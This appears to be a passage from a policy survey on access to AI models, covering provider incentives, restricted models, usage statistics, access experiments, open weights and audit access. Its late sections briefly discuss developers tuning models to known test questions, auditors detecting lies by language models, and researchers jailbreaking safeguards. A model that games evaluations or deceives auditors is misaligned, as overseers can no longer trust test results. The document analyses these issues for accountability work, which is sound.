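The first part of the bracket is the provider's gain from attracting customers to its own app. It depends on how much the service matters to an app's quality (α), the provider's profit margin on its app (m), its market share (S) and each competitor's share (s). The second part is the API income the provider loses when poor service keeps developers away. It depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a developer enters the market (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to service quality (η) and the quality developers get (q). γ measures how quickly the cost of providing the service rises with its quality.

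A provider profits from giving competitors worse service if it gains more from its own app than it loses in API sales. For example, it would profit if its app earned an extra $3 million in profit while it lost $1 million of API income. Anthropic, which got about 80% of its revenue from businesses and its API, may therefore have had little reason to favour its consumer chat app.

In a two-period version of the model, the provider treats developers well until they have built their products, then lowers quality until they are barely willing to stay. The cost of switching limits how far quality can fall. If moving to another provider would cost a firm $100,000, the provider can make its service worth up to $100,000 less to the firm before the firm leaves.

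Besanson adds two measures for models that only some customers can use:

- The **tier gap** is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the public one, divided by the capability of the restricted model. If they score 80 and 60 on a test, the gap is 20/80, or 0.25.
- **Partner exclusivity** is the share of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model. If 95 out of 100 are excluded, it is 0.95.

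Besanson finds that the provider's gain from shutting out competitors rises with the tier gap, as long as some customers are excluded, and with partner exclusivity, as long as the restricted model is better. Besanson multiplies the two measures and treats a product above 0.2 as a warning sign if the provider has not been open about the restriction. The product is about 0.24 in the example, and Besanson estimates it at 0.24 to 0.38 for Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing.

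This describes what a provider stands to gain, not why it restricted a model. A restriction can benefit society if the model is dangerous. Besanson would accept a restriction if the provider publishes its reasons, gives access to competitors with a comparable need, and explains what would have to happen before a wider release. In Besanson's view, Project Glasswing met these conditions in April.

The results depend on some strong assumptions, including that there is only one provider. Besanson argues that the advantage from a restricted model lasts until the provider releases it, but a rival with an equally good model could end it sooner. The formula also assumes identical competitors and a particular pattern of consumer demand, although the basic trade-off would probably hold without those two assumptions.

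The model also assumes that developers pay a fixed fee for access. Real developers pay by the token, so a provider that takes a customer from a developer loses the revenue from the tokens the developer would have bought to serve that customer. The model therefore probably overstates the provider's incentive to discriminate against developers.

The estimates for particular companies are much weaker than the general argument. Besanson gives Google a service gap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with the paper's own values for Google, the formula cannot produce a gap above about 0.08, whatever its market share. The estimate that discrimination costs society $66 billion a year also depends on a guess about the harm to each user. A better test would be to send identical requests through a provider's app and its API for several months and compare the speed, errors and limits.

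### Ways to widen access

| Proposal | Who pays | Who gains | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free plans with advertising | Advertisers, and the provider if they don't cover the cost | People who cannot pay | Users get weaker models, and the provider has a reason to encourage purchases |
| Cheaper plans in poorer countries | The provider, through lower profit per user | People there who have a way to pay | Resellers can buy at the low price and sell elsewhere |
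| Research credits | The provider | The researchers it chooses | Researchers may hesitate to criticise their funder |
| Publicly funded models | Taxpayers | Researchers, and speakers of languages that companies neglect | They are expensive and may fall behind |
| Token taxes | The provider, and its customers if it raises prices | Governments of the countries where people use the models | Higher prices could exclude people who can barely pay now |
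| A legal right to access | Taxpayers or providers, depending on the law | People who cannot afford good models | It is unclear how much of which model people should get |

Lower prices in poorer countries can make commercial sense. If an average subscriber costs $1.50 a month to serve, a provider that charges $2 makes a small profit on someone who would never pay $20. The plan would take 1% of the income of someone who earns $200 a month. But $2 cannot cover heavy use of an expensive agent, so these plans will tend to offer models that cost less to run.

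Research credits are quick to set up and cost the provider less than their face value, because the provider pays only to run the model. But the provider chooses who gets them and can stop offering them at any time. An independent body could choose the recipients instead, which would help researchers whose findings might embarrass the provider.

A company cannot withdraw a publicly funded model. BLOOM, the fully open model from 2022, was trained with public computing power in France and covered 46 human languages, including some that attracted little commercial interest. However, someone still has to pay for the servers to run a published model. A government that wants ordinary people to benefit would also have to fund a hosted service and keep improving the model.

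Irwin and colleagues propose **token taxes** mainly to replace government income lost when AI displaces workers. A provider would pay, for example, 10% of what it charges for tokens, and the money would go to the country where the customer lives. Argentina could collect tax on use by Argentinians even if the servers were in the United States. The tax would widen access only if the government spent the money on access, for instance by buying subscriptions for schools.

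The tax could also widen the language gap. In the earlier example, a 10% tax would add 0.3 cents to the English request and 0.9 cents to the request in the second language. Irwin and colleagues suggest different rates for different languages. In this example, a 3.3% rate for the second language would make the two taxes equal.

Irwin and colleagues want to tax final consumers and exempt sales between businesses. This is also difficult because many consumers have flat or free plans, so their bills do not show a price per token. If a government instead taxed the whole subscription at 10% and the provider passed on the full amount, Plus would cost $22, or 11% of a $200 income. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that higher prices could force out people who can barely afford access, that outsiders cannot yet check token counts reliably, and that companies running their own models could avoid the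 tax.

In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue for a legal right to access AI. They reason that developers train models on knowledge the public produced over centuries, so the public should not have to buy it back. They compare this right to public libraries, which let everyone read regardless of income. They also note that the EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers but gives citizens no right to use AI.

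They expect companies to restrict free access as energy and network capacity run short, and want the law to protect future generations' resources as well as present users. Their forecast of demand is hard to believe because it assumes more than a billion phones could each send 60 AI requests a second. So far, OpenAI has kept everyday text chats unlimited on its free plan. The restrictions have mostly affected the strongest models and agents, where unequal access may matter more.

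A right to basic chat would therefore change little for people in countries that ChatGPT already serves, while a right to the best agents could be extremely expensive. As a compromise, lawmakers could guarantee access for particular purposes, such as schoolwork or help with a benefits claim, and let public bodies choose a model that does the job well enough. They would still have to decide whether someone banned for misuse keeps the right, and who hears appeals.

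## Measuring who benefits from each kind of access

A legal right to AI, or a plan that costs $2 a month, gives people permission to use a model. They may still never use it, or they may get poor answers, or good answers that change nothing in their lives. Studies of who benefits from AI often measure one of these things (access, use, answer quality or effect on people's lives) and draw conclusions about another.

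### Permission, use, success and gain

A nurse in Peru who wants to pass an English exam has access to a chat app if the provider serves Peru and she can afford a plan. She becomes a user when she starts practising with it. Her use is successful if the model explains her mistakes correctly, and she benefits if she passes an exam she would otherwise have failed.

| Quantity | What measures it | What the measure can miss |
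|---|---|---|
| Permission | Lists of supported countries, prices, age and identity rules | People who could use a model but don't |
| Use | Accounts, messages, tokens | Whether the answers helped |
| Success | Ratings of conversations by users or by another model | Errors nobody noticed, and tasks that weren't worth doing |
| Gain | Comparisons of income, learning or output with and without access | Effects on people outside the study |

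Most large datasets measure use, because providers already have the logs. Logs cannot measure how much people benefit, since they don't show what the same people would have achieved without the model.

### Who uses ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 700 million weekly users in July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults. The number of people is somewhat lower because some have more than one account. To find out what people used ChatGPT for, the researchers took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A model sorted the messages, so no researcher read them.

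The sample covers only the Free, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out business and education accounts, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, those who said they were under 18, and those who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. It therefore misses a lot of use at work and in schools.

Even so, the number of work messages on these plans rose from 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million a day in June 2025. Their share of all messages fell from 47% to 27% because other uses grew faster. Someone who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that people were using ChatGPT less for work.

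Some of the value of personal use isn't counted in anyone's income. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to US consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. The estimate comes from experiments on what people would pay to keep it.

Chatterji and colleagues also used first names to estimate users' gender. Among users whose names they could classify, about 80% had typically masculine names in the months after ChatGPT's launch, but only 48% did in June 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that over half of users had typically feminine names. The split varies widely between countries. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users with typically masculine names still dominate in countries such as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. The method also works badly in some countries,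 and OpenAI leaves out those where it cannot classify at least half of the names.

By June 2026, more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English. In the 2025 study, 18- to 25-year-olds sent a disproportionate share of messages, about 46% of those from users who gave their age. The share from people over 35 has since risen in nearly every country, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

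### How fast growth can widen a gap

Since July 2023, the number of weekly ChatGPT users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia and in countries that score low on the UN's Human Development Index. OpenAI's charts show growth relative to each region's starting level, so they do not show which regions use ChatGPT most.

Suppose the share of adults who use a chatbot rises from 1% to 5% in one country and from 20% to 45% in another:

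| | Before | After | Multiplied by | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| Country B | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 25 |
| Gap between them | 19 points | 40 points | | |

Use grew more than twice as fast in Country A as in Country B, but the gap between them more than doubled. From the same figures, a company could accurately report that use is growing fastest in the poorer country, and a campaigner that the poorer country is falling further behind. Country A may eventually catch up, because Country B cannot multiply its use by 2.25 again without passing 100%, but 95% of Country A's adults are not using the technology now.

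In August 2026, OpenAI announced that "the adoption gap is closing". Its main evidence was a ranking of countries by messages per person, in which Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most in the second quarter. As with growth rates, a country can do well in this comparison while falling further behind the leader. A country that goes from one message per person to two may overtake nine others just above it, but if the leading country goes from 20 to 25 in the same period, the gap between them grows from 19 to 23.

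Rich countries rise in the ranking as well as poor ones. Haiti climbed from 91st to 82nd in the first quarter of 2026, but Japan and Austria were also among the ten biggest risers. Tracking messages per person in each country over several years would give better evidence of whether the gap is closing.

Other data suggest the opposite. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites a Microsoft estimate that by late 2025 the Global North was adopting AI twice as fast as the Global South. This can be consistent with OpenAI's figures if Microsoft counted percentage points added, as in the last column of the table, while OpenAI measured each region's growth relative to its own earlier level.

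### Where people use Claude

Anthropic's figures show the size of the gap more directly. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, located a million Claude conversations from one week in August 2025 by internet address. They then calculated a usage index for each country:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the world's working-age population

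A country with 2% of Claude use and 1% of the working-age people scores 2. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57 and the United States 3.62, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Claude use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

Across countries, a 1% higher income per person was associated with about 0.7% more use of Claude per person. At that rate, a country with twice the income per person of another would use Claude about 60% more per person. Higher income may not be the direct cause, since richer countries also have better internet connections and more office jobs.

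This gap has not narrowed. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that use was as concentrated in November 2025 as it had been in August. Its March report (Anthropic, 2026) found that the top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, had risen from 45% to 48% by February. Within the United States, states that used Claude less were catching up, but more slowly than before. Anthropic's estimate of the time needed to reach roughly equal use rose from 2–5 years to 5–9 years.

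These numbers cover only one company, whose users write far more code than most people do. Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study were about programming, while computing and mathematical tasks made up over a third of Claude conversations. Claude is also unavailable in some countries, which explains part of the gap in use between countries.

High use in a place does not always benefit the people who live there. Utah had the second-highest use per person in the United States, just behind Washington, DC, but Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of Utah's activity might have come from coordinated abuse.

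### Schoolwork, leisure and language

Two countries can use AI the same amount but for very different things. Daepp and Slaughter studied Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Their sample of 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations included up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user. Sampling similar numbers of users from each country let them compare Malawi with Germany without German users dominating the results, but their totals therefore do not represent worldwide use.

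Schoolwork was the main purpose for most of these users in two-thirds of countries. It was more common in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.64 with income per person), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69). Early research on the internet found almost the reverse, that disadvantaged people spent more of their time online on entertainment.

This pattern could be good news for poorer countries if students there are learning more. But students may just be among the first people to try AI in any country, and if so, the pattern will fade as other people start using it. Professionals in richer countries may also have been paying for better products for work and using the free chatbot only for leisure. It is also unclear how much students are learning, since a pupil who asks for help with an essay may be learning to write or may be getting out of the work.

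The evidence on paid work is less consistent. Daepp and Slaughter found that paid work made up a larger share of use in poorer countries, while Anthropic's January report found that work was a more common use of Claude in richer ones. Both found more schoolwork in poorer countries. The two studies cover different products, and Daepp and Slaughter included only people with at least five conversations.

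Language may also limit what people get from a chatbot. In Africa and Asia, people wrote to Copilot in English more often than the number of English speakers there would suggest. Daepp and Slaughter compared language use with the average scores of 15 models on a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning. Languages with scores below about 65% were rarely used. The average score was 64.6% for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% for those of Africa.

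This is consistent with people switching to English because models work less well in their own language, where requests may also cost more. But Daepp and Slaughter did not test what happens when a model improves, and models now handle many languages much better than in 2024. Comparing use before and after a major improvement in one language, such as Hausa, would show how much quality affects use.

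### Are experienced users more successful?

Researchers mostly have to rely on a model to judge success on a large scale. Chatterji and colleagues used one to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. By July 2025, it classified more than four users as satisfied for every dissatisfied one. This measures whether people liked the answer, so a student who is pleased with a wrong answer and copies it into an essay can count as satisfied.

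Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether each conversation achieved its aim. In the January report, Claude rated 78% of conversations about everyday personal tasks as successful, compared with 61% of those about software development. The personal tasks were easier, and Claude estimated that people could have done 96% of them without help, so users can gain little from a kind of task even when its success rate is high.

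The March report compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They also brought different tasks, so Anthropic compared experienced and new users doing the same kind of task, such as valuing a company, and the difference fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also accounted for the model, country and type of use.

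If this difference comes from practice, early users have an advantage that could grow. A country where most people start two years late would have fewer users, and they would be less skilled. But the comparison does not follow the same people over time. Early users may always have been better at explaining what they wanted, and people who got bad results may have left before Anthropic took its sample. A better test would be to train a random half of new users and see whether they become more successful than the rest.

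### What the interface changes

Anthropic sorts conversations by how people divide the work with Claude. In automation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, and may ask for corrections. In augmentation, the user works through the task with Claude, for example by learning about a topic, improving a draft or asking for feedback on their own work.

In August 2025, 77% of the API records that Appel and colleagues sampled were automation and 12% were augmentation, while conversations in the Claude app were split almost evenly between the two. More automation is to be expected when software sends requests without a person present. A shop can use the API to sort 10,000 customer emails overnight, but it would not pay someone to discuss each email with a chatbot.

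The 77% figure is now out of date. Automation still made up about three-quarters of API records in the January report, but its share had fallen sharply by the March report. Claude Code's share of API traffic had also grown.

The API data are also seriously limited because each record contains only one request and one response, even if they come from the middle of a long exchange. If a tutoring app sends Claude ten messages from a pupil, Anthropic may see one instruction and one answer instead of the whole lesson. Some of what it counts as automation may therefore be part of a collaboration.

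The same problem affects comparisons of success. In the January report, Claude classified 67% of chat conversations as successful, compared with 49% of API records. People in a chat can correct a misunderstanding, which probably explains some of the difference. But an API customer's software may also send a second request to fix a bad answer, and Anthropic would not connect the two requests.

In June 2026, Anthropic separated the effect of the interface from that of the model by rating how much freedom Claude had to make decisions, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, its tool for office tasks. About a third of the difference arose because people produced different things in Claude Code, and the rest because they delegated more when producing the same things.

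In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

Claude Code sessions also used Anthropic's more capable Opus models more often (54%, against 10% in chat and Cowork). But when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The product therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, though people who like to delegate may also choose Claude Code. An experiment that assigned people to an interface could separate the two explanations.

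Women and men also use these interfaces differently. In a survey linked to usage data, women's sessions were 6.3 percentage points less likely to be in Claude Code than those of men in similar occupations, and women automated less. So even if equal numbers of women and men used AI, they might not use agents equally. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, so the survey is a poor guide to the gender balance among AI users.

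### Who keeps the savings

The June report also found that work in better-paid occupations used more computing power. Anthropic matched each work conversation in chat and Cowork to the occupation that usually does that task, then divided the occupations into three groups by pay. A typical conversation in the top group used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the bottom group. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn, and people took 1.53 times as many turns.

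People in the top group thus did more of the work themselves and also got more from Claude. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that AI is assisting workers on valuable tasks instead of replacing them. That may be right for now, but the number of turns indicates only that someone was involved, not whether a firm needs as many people as before.

Anthropic also guesses the occupation from the task. If a receptionist asks Claude to plan a marketing campaign, the conversation is counted as a marketing manager's work. The pattern also has big exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

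Token counts do not show who gets the money that AI saves. Suppose a firm's staff spend five minutes processing each of 1,000 invoices, which costs $2,500 at $30 an hour. The firm automates the work through an API for $100, and staff spend one minute checking each invoice, which costs $500. The firm saves $1,900.

| What happens next | Who gains most |
|---|---|
| The firm keeps the savings as profit | Its owners |
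| Competitors do the same and prices fall | Its customers |
| The firm raises pay or shortens the working week | Its staff |
| The provider raises its price to $1,500 | The provider |

In the first three cases, the provider's logs could look the same, and the firm needs 67 fewer hours of work on invoices. It could give its invoice staff better work or dismiss them.

Automation gives owners more opportunity to cut staff than augmentation does, because no one has to take part in each task. But augmentation can also reduce jobs if four people with a chatbot can do the work of five. Finding out which is happening requires labour market data, which so far are mixed. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found little change across the economy, and others that found firms in exposed industries hired fewer junior workers while senior employment held steady or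 grew.

In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, 86% reported working faster, 82% reported doing a wider range of work, and 69% reported doing it better. 57% felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. Users who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects.

These answers do not show that delegation raises pay. The survey left out people with fewer than five recent sessions, so it missed many who had tried Claude and given up. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Enthusiasts may also be more likely both to delegate and to expect good results. Respondents were more worried about their junior colleagues than about themselves, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

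### Experiments that gave people access

An experiment can measure the benefit of access by giving it to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with a similar group without it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) reviews earlier studies of customer support and professional writing, which mostly found that AI made people more productive, especially those with less experience.

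Programming experiments have also found gains. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reviews one in which developers with GitHub Copilot finished a set task about 56% faster, and another in which developers at two companies completed about 26% more tasks. At the time, Copilot suggested code as developers typed, so these results may not apply to a chat app.

Results have been worse when people had to judge advice for themselves. In a five-month experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, while a comparison group got an ordinary business guide. On average, the adviser did not change business performance. Owners who started out doing well improved by about 15%, while those who started out doing badly did about 8% worse. The struggling owners asked about harder problems. Both strong and struggling owners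 used the adviser, so a count of active users would not have shown who benefited.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4 to high-school students in Turkey while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat interface scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without GPT-4. On a later exam without the model, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They did even better on the practice problems, and the harm to their exam results largely disappeared.

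A provider would have seen successful conversations in both groups of students. Both groups used the same underlying model, but the interface design determined whether students ended up worse off. This matters for countries where schoolwork is the most common use of AI.

These experiments used models that are now more than three years old. Newer models probably give business owners better advice. But a better model may not help students learn if they just want the answer, because it will give them the right one more often.

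### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded. The ban applied to everyone in Italy at once, regardless of skill or enthusiasm, so researchers could study its effect on people's work.

Two teams looked at activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Both compared the change in Italy with the change in nearby countries that had no ban. For example, if activity fell by 8% in Italy and by 2% in France, they would attribute a fall of about 6 percentage points to the ban. This assumes that, without the ban, activity would have changed by the same percentage in both countries.

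| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared Italy with | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after | Eight weeks before, the four weeks of the ban, and four weeks after |
| Less experienced programmers | Produced more without ChatGPT | Produced less without ChatGPT |
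| Experienced programmers | Did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs | Lost more in learning and sharing knowledge than in output |

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and that the quality of their work improved. These programmers may have been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes because they couldn't spot them. In a separate study they cite, ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

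Bonabi and colleagues found that losing ChatGPT reduced developers' output by 6.4% and their use of programming languages that were new to them by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. They argue that four days is too short to judge software projects, which go through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is a fair criticism, but a longer period also makes it more likely that something else affected Italy and not its neighbours.

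The results also depend heavily on how researchers choose their data. An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that the output of about 8,000 professional users fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. The large drop disappeared with more programmers and different measures.

The ban also didn't cut Italians off from AI completely. Some got around it with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, so the measured effect should be smaller than the effect of losing AI entirely. Bonabi and colleagues' average also includes programmers who never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of the programmers had relied on it and all of those had stopped using it, a 6.4% average fall in output would mean that each of them lost about 26%. That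 is a large effect for a chatbot in early 2023, which is a reason to treat the estimate cautiously.

Neither study measured income. A programmer can save code to GitHub more often without writing better software or earning more, and can try a new programming language without mastering it. Together, the studies are good evidence that access affects people differently, but weak evidence about whether beginners gained from ChatGPT.

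### Testing "agentic inequality"

Sharp and colleagues define **agentic inequality** as differences in power and outcomes that arise because people have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality or number. They think agents could divide people more than earlier technologies did, because someone with many agents can delegate work on the scale of a large staff, and because agents can compete directly with each other on their owners' behalf.

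They present this only as a risk. Agents could also help people who have never had expert assistance, for instance by finding benefits they are entitled to and filling in the forms. Most of the evidence they discuss on jobs and productivity comes from before agents were common.

| Type of inequality | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: whether someone can use an agent at all | Claude use rises with national income, and the cheapest ChatGPT plans lack personal agents | Use of agents by household income |
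| Quality: how capable, fast and reliable the agent is | People choose stronger models for better-paid kinds of work | Whether the better model earned them more |
| Quantity: how many agents someone can run | Teams of varied agents can do better on hard tasks, but many similar ones add little | How many agents rich and poor users run, and what they gain |

The usage data are mixed. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with less Claude use delegated whole tasks more often, even after allowing for differences in the tasks, so delegation is not limited to rich countries. But people in poorer countries may delegate more because they have less time or expertise to check the results, as with the Kenyan business owners who did worse with advice.

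Whether unequal agents do harm depends partly on whether people are competing. If a poor student has a good tutor and a rich student has an excellent one, both can learn more than before. But in a negotiation, one side's gain is often the other's loss. If a seller would accept $8,000 for a used car and a buyer would pay up to $10,000, a better agent might get the seller $9,700 instead of $9,000. The buyer then pays $700 more, however much their own agent has improved since last year.

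*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites some early evidence of this effect from studies in which weaker agents predictably lost out when they negotiated with stronger ones. The paper leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequality, since people already negotiate with unequal skill, knowledge and lawyers. It also argues that agents could reduce online platforms' considerable power over their users. A cheap agent that compares every seller's price could save a poor household more than the household loses by having a weaker negotiator.

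Researchers could test the hypothesis by randomly giving 3,000 households no agent, a basic agent or the best one available, and asking them to renegotiate their phone and insurance contracts. They would also need to vary the agents that the companies use, and record how much each household saved after paying for its agent. The results would strongly support Sharp and colleagues' worry if households with the basic agent saved money when negotiating with human staff but lost money when negotiating with the companies' best agents. The worry would look much weaker if poorer households saved as much as richer ones, even with the basic agent.

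## Making access decisions accountable

The companies that run the strongest models decide who may use them, and the people affected usually have no say in the rules. Shevlane calls this an obvious criticism of structured access. A developer that sells AI services might make decisions that suit its business, and outsiders might be unable to hold it to account.

### Does hosted access concentrate power?

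Shevlane first replies that governments can regulate how providers use their control. For example, a shop decides whom to serve, but it cannot legally sell alcohol to children.

Shevlane's 2022 argument shows only that hosted access can be accountable. Four years later, the main US agreement with AI developers is voluntary, and the government has not published its framework for early access to new models.

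His second reply is that people who download a model have no say over how others use it. This draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom and a power. A teacher has the freedom to make worksheets with a downloaded model but no power to stop someone else from using it to spread lies about the school. A provider has that power, and the public could in principle share it.

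"Democratisation" can likewise mean that many people can use a technology, or that its users collectively influence how developers design and deploy it. ChatGPT is democratic only in the first sense. Publishing a model's weights makes the second harder to achieve. If a country voted to stop chatbots from imitating its politicians, a provider could apply the rule to everyone there who used its service, but nobody could enforce it on private copies of a published model.

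Shevlane argues that wide availability may help the powerful most, and gives handcuffs as an example. Anyone can buy them, but they mostly help the police, who have the legal authority to arrest people. The comparison suits surveillance software better than a general language model. A tenant needs no special authority to ask a model whether an eviction notice is valid, and may gain more from the answer than a landlord who already has a lawyer.

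Providers can also use their control to restrain the powerful, for instance by refusing to serve a government that wants to use AI for political repression. Anthropic restricted what the Pentagon could do with Claude, but the Pentagon's response showed that a government can penalize a provider for setting such limits.

### The best case for open weights

Defenders of open-weight release can accept that it gives nobody power over other users. Their best answer is that it also prevents anyone from taking the model away. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access within hours, which would not have happened to someone with a downloaded model.

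Open weights can also restrain a provider whose customers never download a model. If the provider raises its prices or refuses too many reasonable requests, customers can switch to an open-weight model hosted by another company. The freedom to use such a model can therefore reduce a provider's power, even if it does not transfer that power to the public.

People can also study an open-weight model without persuading a provider that their idea is promising. Solaiman and colleagues warn that providers who select researchers by priority field may miss contributions they did not foresee. Some work, such as research on a model's internal mechanisms, often requires the weights.

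This argument is good for most models but weaker for one that could help someone cause mass deaths, because the victims would have had no say in its release and nobody could recall the model once it was published. However, if a model is too dangerous to publish, people who need it have no open alternative, so it matters more that the provider makes fair decisions and lets outsiders check them.

### What an ordinary API shows

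An outsider with an API account can test a model for discrimination by sending it 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing its ratings. Access that shows only a model's outputs is called black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system.

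*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that testers who can only see a system's inputs and outputs may miss problems, because they cannot try every possible input and have to guess which ones might reveal a flaw. If the system refuses to explain how to make a poison, testers cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

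Hidden instructions add to the uncertainty. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reports that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and can change them quickly. If the CV test gives different results a month later, the tester may not know whether the provider changed the model or the prompt. Publishing the prompt would help only partly, because models do not always follow their instructions.

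Casper and colleagues distinguish these levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can add |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Standard tests and attempts to get around safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by that information |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to fine-tune | Stronger attacks, study of internal mechanisms, searches for hidden abilities |
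| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the system |

Running white-box tests on the provider's own servers would answer part of the worry about theft.

Auditors do not need the deepest access for every question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network as the auditor and varied its size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model's internals it could see.

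The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, and more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals. In the second, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and access to the internals was decisive. The third was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing one hidden layer was crucial, but seeing more did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

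An auditor denied access to a model's internals can therefore sometimes use more queries instead, but not if the company might be manipulating the evidence. The first two tasks used small classifiers, so the results do not show how much access an auditor of Claude or GPT-6 would need.

No amount of testing through an API shows whom a provider has turned away, or why. That requires the provider's records.

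### Access and protection for researchers

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers. Some had dropped projects because they couldn't get enough access to suitable models. Others could observe a behaviour but not explain it, because they didn't know how the developer had trained the model.

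A proposed "research API" would give sufficiently trusted researchers working on relevant projects access to token probabilities, fine-tuning, information about training data, and families of related models that differ in size or training. It would also keep old model versions available. Otherwise, a provider could retire a model halfway through a year-long study, and nobody could repeat the first half.

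Such programmes have to choose whom to admit. Meta's programme for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, was for researchers in universities, government and civil society. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) asks how to stop such programmes from entrenching existing inequalities between institutions. OpenAI's academic plan for its biology models still has this problem, because it accepts only US universities.

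Researchers also need protection when they test safeguards. A good-faith attempt to jailbreak a model can look just like an attack, so the provider may ban or sue the researcher. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that providers adopt a safe harbour, a promise not to punish responsible testing, and give researchers faster appeals. It also recommends that policymakers create an access programme run by an independent intermediary.

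Attackers could claim to be researchers, so a safe harbour should depend on what people do. It could protect someone who tests only their own account, reports a flaw privately and gives the provider time to fix it. A provider can only promise not to act against that person itself, so protection from prosecution would have to come from the government.

Providers have security reasons for limiting deeper access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to specify these reasons in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the framework for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts, some from AI companies.

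The framework has three levels of access: black-box, grey-box and white-box. It compares six types of access, such as reading a model's internals or seeing its training data, against seven risks, including model theft, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work ends. It then matches the risks with precautions. For example, an evaluator who needs token probabilities for two weeks could get only those, through an account that expires after two weeks.

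A shared list like this makes it harder for a provider to refuse access just by mentioning security, because an evaluator can ask which risk the provider means and why the usual precautions are not enough. But the framework is more helpful for working out how to grant access safely than for deciding when a provider must grant it. It does not define "sufficient access", which signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to give independent evaluators.

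### Auditors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally. Such tests also miss weaknesses in the company's procedures, such as gaps in its monitoring.

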